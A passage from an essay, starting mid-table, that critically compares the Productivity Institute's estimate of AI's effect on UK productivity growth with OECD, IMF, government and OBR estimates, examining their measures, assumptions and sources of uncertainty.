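| Low adoption | 50% | 30% | 25% | 3.8% | 0.37 |
| High adoption | 50% | 60% | 25% | 7.5% | 0.73 |
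| Small saving | 50% | 40% | 15% | 3.0% | 0.30 |
| Large saving | 50% | 40% | 55% | 11.0% | 1.05 |
| Everything low | 23% | 30% | 15% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| Everything high | 80% | 60% | 55% | 26.4% | 2.37 |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, their errors multiply too, which is why the highest result is more than twenty times the lowest. Acemoglu's own estimate, which Filippucci and colleagues put at about 0.1 points a year, is at the bottom of this range. He expected firms to find AI worth using for under 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years.

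TPI's range is therefore too narrow to express the real uncertainty. Raising or lowering any one input by a fifth would move the estimate from the midpoint of 0.6 to outside the range, and nobody knows AI adoption in 2036 that precisely. The limits of 0.5 and 0.7 may come from two scenarios, or from two versions of one assumption.

### The OECD's estimate

Filippucci and colleagues apply the formula to each sector separately. They start with a saving of 30%, the average of the three experimental results with the smallest margins of error. They count it as a gain in total factor productivity, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer. If AI saved only labour, and labour made up two thirds of the cost, a 30% saving in time would cut the total cost by 20% instead of 30%.

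The OECD economists measure exposure using ratings of whether AI could significantly speed up each task in an American database of occupations. In finance, publishing, IT and professional services, 50% to 80% of tasks are exposed, compared with about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The lower figures are for the language models of 2023 alone, and the higher ones include software built on top of them.

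To measure adoption, the researchers wanted the share of firms that use AI for all their exposed tasks. No statistics office collects this, so they used the share that regularly use AI in core business functions, which excludes occasional uses such as writing an email. British data were not comparable with those of most other countries, so the researchers predicted the UK's current rate from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. They then considered three scenarios, in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity, as fast as mobile phones, or at a speed in between, like computers and the internet.

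The OECD's results for the G7 are 0.2 to 0.4 points of labour productivity growth a year in the slow scenario, 0.5 to 1.0 in the medium one and 0.8 to 1.3 in the fast one. The UK and the US have the highest results, at 0.4 to 1.3 points across the scenarios. TPI's range is above the OECD's slow scenario for the UK and probably below its medium one.

This comparison works only if TPI also means labour productivity. In *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), an earlier OECD paper, AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to total factor productivity but 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity. The second measure is higher because firms that become more productive find it worthwhile to invest more, which gives each worker more equipment. If capital eventually grows in step with output and receives a third of income, as in the earlier example of an office, the relationship is:

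labour productivity growth = total factor productivity growth ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 × total factor productivity growth

If TPI's estimate is for total factor productivity, it is equivalent to 0.75 to 1.05 points a year of labour productivity growth. If it is for labour productivity, only 0.33 to 0.47 points would come from using resources better, and the rest would come from having more equipment.

*Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives a range similar to TPI's, 0.3 to 0.7 points a year, but for total factor productivity in the US. It puts gains in other G7 countries at up to 50% smaller. The paper is a review in the *International Productivity Monitor*, a journal that TPI lists among its own research.

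### The IMF's estimate

Bellon and colleagues based their UK estimate on a model of how firms decide whether to use AI. The model has 100 sectors, each with many tasks. For each task, a firm compares the cost of AI with the wages of the people who do it now, and switches to AI if it is cheaper. As the cost of AI falls, firms use it for more tasks. The researchers set the model so that AI eventually raises capital's share of national income by about 10 percentage points, as the automation of routine work did in Britain between 1980 and 2014. They assume that AI takes 17 years to do this, half as long as the earlier wave of automation took.

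After ten years, total factor productivity is 1.4% higher than it would have been without AI and output is 8.0% higher, or 0.14 and 0.77 points a year. Under the rule of thumb in the previous section, that productivity gain would raise output by only 2.1%. The IMF's output figure is much larger because machines take over work that people used to do, so firms need far more capital to run the same kind of business. Most of the 8% therefore comes from buying computers, software and computing services. The researchers add that the output figure may overstate Britain's gain if firms buy some of those services from abroad.

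The IMF staff describe the 1.4% as consistent with an earlier IMF study by Misch and others, which found that AI could add 0.1 to 0.5% a year to British total factor productivity. But that study covers gains over five years, while the new paper's gain takes ten. A gain of 1.4% is 0.28 points a year over five years and 0.14 over ten, so even if the two studies agree on the total, the new paper's annual rate is half as high.

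The model also assumes that AI saves 27% of the cost of each task it takes over. Bellon and colleagues describe 27% as the average of three experiments: Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer support, Noy and Zhang's study of writing, and a study of programmers. But 27% is the average of only the first two results, 14% for customer support and 40% for writing. The programming study found a gain of about 55%, and including it would raise the average to roughly 36%.

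TPI's claims about faster tasks also come from these two experiments. The OECD economists mention the same 14% and similar research on writing. Agreement between the estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because results from a few hundred people writing press releases and a few thousand answering support questions influence all of them.

### Figures from the government and others

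CBI's *AI Skills Report* cites the highest estimate, a government analysis which found that full adoption of AI could raise productivity by around 1.5% a year, "delivering an estimated £47 billion annually". In a £3 trillion economy, 1.5% is £45 billion, so the two figures describe the same gain only in the first year. If productivity grew by an extra 1.5% every year for ten years, it would end up 16% higher, and the extra output would be worth almost £500 billion a year. The £47 billion is therefore best understood as the amount each further year would add. Because the estimate assumes full adoption, it is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

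The Learning and Work Institute, which researches skills and employment, published a much lower figure with the Rigby Foundation in September 2026. Business Quarter's *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize* (2026) reports it as a productivity gain of around 2.3% by 2035 in the central scenario, if Britain trains its workforce comprehensively. Over nine years that is about 0.25 points a year.

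It is hard to tell what the 2.3% measures. In one notice, the institute says AI could bring a net gain of up to £80 billion by 2035. In another, published the same day, it says investment in AI skills could add £80 billion. AI's whole contribution would be at most half of what TPI expects from closing the gap if the first description is right, while training alone would produce between a third and a half of TPI's figure if the second is. *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (Woollacott, 2026) lists a tax credit for employers who provide training among the report's proposals.

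The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the government's official economic forecasts, thinks AI could add up to 0.8 points to productivity growth over the next decade, according to the news summary *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*. The estimate is very uncertain, and most of the gain would come in the second half of the decade.

| Source | Measure | Horizon | Points a year | Main condition |
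|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Productivity Institute | "Productivity" | Unclear | 0.5–0.7 | Firms close the AI ambition gap |
| Acemoglu | Labour productivity, as the OECD economists report it | 10 years | About 0.1 | AI is worth using for few tasks |
| Filippucci and colleagues, UK | Labour productivity | 10 years | 0.4–1.3 | 30% to about 60% of firms use AI intensively |
| Misch and others, UK | Total factor productivity | 5 years | 0.1–0.5 | Varies by scenario |
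| Bellon and colleagues, UK | Total factor productivity | 10 years | 0.14 | AI keeps getting cheaper |
| Bellon and colleagues, UK | Output | 10 years | 0.77 | The same, with heavy investment |
| Government, cited by the CBI | "Productivity" | Unclear | 1.5 | Full adoption |
| Learning and Work Institute | "Productivity" | To 2035 | About 0.25 | Comprehensive training |
| OBR | "Productivity" | 10 years | Up to 0.8 | Most gains come after five years |

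TPI's headline of 0.5 to 0.7 points is much easier to believe if it means output per hour than if it means total factor productivity. It would be an unremarkable figure for labour productivity, since it is in the lower half of the OECD's range for the UK and a little below the IMF's figure for output. It would be very optimistic for total factor productivity, because its low end is the top of the range from Misch and others.

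Even so, the gain would be large by British standards. In November 2025 the OBR expected underlying productivity growth of 0.7% in 2026, rising to 1.0% in 2030, as reported by Moore, in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. An extra 0.7 points would have doubled the rate for 2026, and an extra 0.5 would have raised the rate for 2030 by half. (The OBR has published newer forecasts since, and the ONS has changed how it measures hours.)

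### The value of removing obstacles

Most of these estimates compare a future with AI to one without it, but TPI's claim seems to be about the difference between using AI badly and using it well. Two scenarios in the IMF paper are closer to this, because they estimate how much more Britain would gain from AI if the government removed particular obstacles.

One obstacle is uncertainty about what regulators allow. Bellon and colleagues assume that it prevents 20% of potential AI use and that reform would halve this loss. The 20% comes from a survey in which just over a fifth of executives worldwide said compliance requirements greatly limited their use of AI. That is a weak basis for the figure, since the share of executives who report such limits can differ from the share of AI use their firms give up.

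The other obstacle is a shortage of specialists, such as engineers who can connect an AI model to a company's own systems. They earn about 14% more than comparable workers, which raises the cost of AI for every firm that needs them. In the economic model, training and immigration provide 43% more specialists by the tenth year, which halves this pay premium.

| Extra gain after ten years | Total factor productivity | Output |
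|---|---|---|
| Clearer regulation | 0.35 points | 1.72 points |
| More specialists | 0.31 points | 1.58 points |
| Sum | 0.66 points | 3.30 points |

The sum of the two policies' effects is equivalent to about 0.3 points a year of extra output growth, or less than 0.1 points of total factor productivity growth. Bellon and colleagues say the two policies together could increase AI's output gains by two thirds, but that matches only their five-year results. After ten years, the sum is about 41% of the baseline gain.

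If closing TPI's gap includes fixing both problems, better management would have to add another 0.2 to 0.4 points a year to reach TPI's range. The IMF model can't be used to judge whether that is realistic, because it has no separate term for how well firms organise their work. In the model, halving two serious obstacles adds less than TPI's lower figure, even on the measure that gives the larger gain.

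The IMF staff also see the skills problem differently from TPI, which wants firms to prepare their employees to experiment. Bellon and colleagues welcome the government's short introductory courses for the general public but doubt that they are enough, because the worst shortages are of professionals and managers who can build and introduce AI systems. Both could be right about different firms, since a letting agency needs employees who can use a chatbot sensibly, while an insurer that wants AI to process its claims needs engineers.

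### Workers helped or replaced

TPI claims that Britain leads six countries in the share of workers whom AI is likely to help rather than replace. This claim combines the ideas of exposure and complementarity. A job is exposed if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. It has high *complementarity* if AI is more likely to make the worker more productive than to replace them. Managers and professionals mostly have exposed jobs with high complementarity, while clerks have exposed jobs with low complementarity. A roofer's job has little exposure.

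The source is very probably a chart in the IMF paper, which was published three months before TPI's announcement. The chart uses data from a 2023 study by Pizzinelli and others to compare six countries: the UK, the US, Brazil, Colombia, South Africa and India. Nearly two thirds of British workers are in occupations exposed to AI, and more than half of those are in occupations with high complementarity. AI is therefore likely to help about a third of the workforce, or somewhat more, in their jobs.

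If this is the source, Britain leads one rich country and four middle-income ones. Many more of the people in those four work in farming, street trading and manual jobs, so Britain would lead them in almost any comparison of office jobs. Only the lead over the US is informative. The chart doesn't compare Britain with Germany, France or the Netherlands, which compete with it for much of the same business.

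The OECD's figures are a better test for rich countries, although they measure only exposure. The five most exposed sectors make up about 25% of the US economy, 23% of the UK's and around 15% of Germany's, Italy's and Japan's. So the UK has an advantage over some of its peers, but on this measure it is behind the US.

A country can also have both the largest share of workers whom AI will help and the largest share whom it could replace. Suppose that 60% of jobs in one country are exposed to AI, including 33% of all jobs that have high complementarity. In another country, 20% of jobs are exposed, including 15% of all jobs that have high complementarity. The first country ranks higher on TPI's measure, but 27% of its workers are in exposed jobs where replacement is more likely, compared with 5% in the second. Britain resembles the first country, since a little under a third of its workforce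 is in exposed jobs with low complementarity.

It is also doubtful that high complementarity raises productivity. In the task-based formula, a saving of 25% counts the same whether the worker keeps or loses the job. In the IMF model, the gains come from replacing labour with cheaper AI, and Bellon and colleagues expect Britain to benefit partly because its labour is relatively expensive. A country whose workers are hard to replace may have fewer redundancies and less resistance to new tools, which could raise growth indirectly by speeding up adoption.

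The jobs that AI is supposed to help may also be slow to change. Bellon and colleagues list managers, doctors, teachers, lawyers and people in finance among the occupations most affected by regulatory uncertainty, and these make up much of the group. For example, a solicitor who remains legally responsible for a contract still has to read it, even if AI drafted it quickly.

### Why the gains could be smaller

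British firms would have to change a great deal to reach the adoption rates in these models. If half of all tasks are exposed and the saving is the OECD's 30%, firms would have to use AI for between 34% and 48% of the exposed tasks within ten years to reach TPI's range. If the range is for labour productivity, and investment grows in line with the rule of thumb, the share falls to between 23% and 32%.

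According to the ONS, only about 3.5% of British firms with ten or more staff used AI extensively in June 2026. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and then much faster, so this low starting point does not rule out 30% by 2034. The ONS figure may also leave out firms that the OECD would count, because a firm can use AI in one core function without calling its use extensive. But the OECD economists then assume that such a firm uses AI for all its exposed tasks, when an insurer, for example, might use it for claims but not for accounts.

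The formula also assumes that people and money move to where AI makes them most useful. If Allas is right, this happens slowly in Britain. The formula also applies savings from customer support and short documents to tax advice and medical records, where checking takes longer and mistakes are more serious.

The IMF assumes in its baseline that Britain has dealt with slow planning decisions, expensive energy and the shortage of finance for growing firms, although the reforms have yet to take full effect. Bellon and colleagues call their results an illustration of how much different policies could matter, rather than a forecast.

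Higher prices are another risk, because Britain buys its most advanced AI from a few foreign companies. In the IMF model, a 25% increase in the cost of adopting foreign AI cuts the five-year gain in output from 3.26% to 0.54%, a loss of about £82 billion a year. The gain in total factor productivity falls from 0.53% to 0.08%. A less capable British alternative would recover roughly half of the lost output.

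The effect is so large mainly because of how the model treats costs. In the model, the cost of adopting AI falls in a straight line to a fifth of its original level over 17 years, so after five years it is still at 76%, and a 25% increase brings it back up to 96%. But the price of using AI models has been falling by roughly 90% a year, according to figures the researchers cite, so a 25% increase would cancel only a few weeks of that fall. That comparison understates the effect of the increase, because adoption also includes connecting AI to a firm's systems and training people to use it, which do not get cheaper nearly as fast.

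### Why the gains could be larger

The models are based on AI that is out of date. The OECD's exposure ratings assume the language models of 2023, with or without extra software, and the savings come from experiments with tools from 2020 to 2023. AI agents now complete many jobs that those tools could not do. If better tools doubled the saving in the illustration from 25% to 50%, the gain would rise to 10% over ten years, or nearly 1 point a year, with the same number of firms using AI. The gain would be larger still if better tools also made more tasks worth handing over. For the same reason, an estimate of TPI's gap based on evidence from 2023 would be too low by 2026, even if it was right at first.

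The formula counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products. A similar calculation in 1995 would have included the time email saved on letters, but not online shopping or video streaming. The IMF model has a related limitation because it is based on Britain's current mix of industries. Bellon and colleagues think this probably makes their estimate of long-run gains too low.

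AI could also speed up research. Answering customers' questions more cheaply raises productivity once, whereas discovering new materials or medicines faster could raise the growth rate for as long as the faster pace continues. Bellon and colleagues report that published estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity in advanced economies range from below 1% to 35% over a decade. The possibility of faster research helps explain this range. The upper figure is about 3 points a year, more than four times the top of TPI's range.

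An increase of 0.5 to 0.7 points would not be unusual for a major technology. Information technology added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth during the boom that began in the mid-1990s, according to research that Filippucci and colleagues cite. Bellon and colleagues note that most of the gains went to industries that used computers, such as retail, finance and business services, rather than to those that made them. Bart van Ark, TPI's first leader, and other researchers attribute America's advantage over Europe partly to new business processes. TPI makes essentially the same argument about AI.

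The British experience fits that argument less well. Between 1995 and 2006, total factor productivity grew almost as fast in the UK as in the US, so British firms seem to have used their computers nearly as well as American firms did. Output per hour still grew more slowly in the UK, mainly because British workers received less new equipment.
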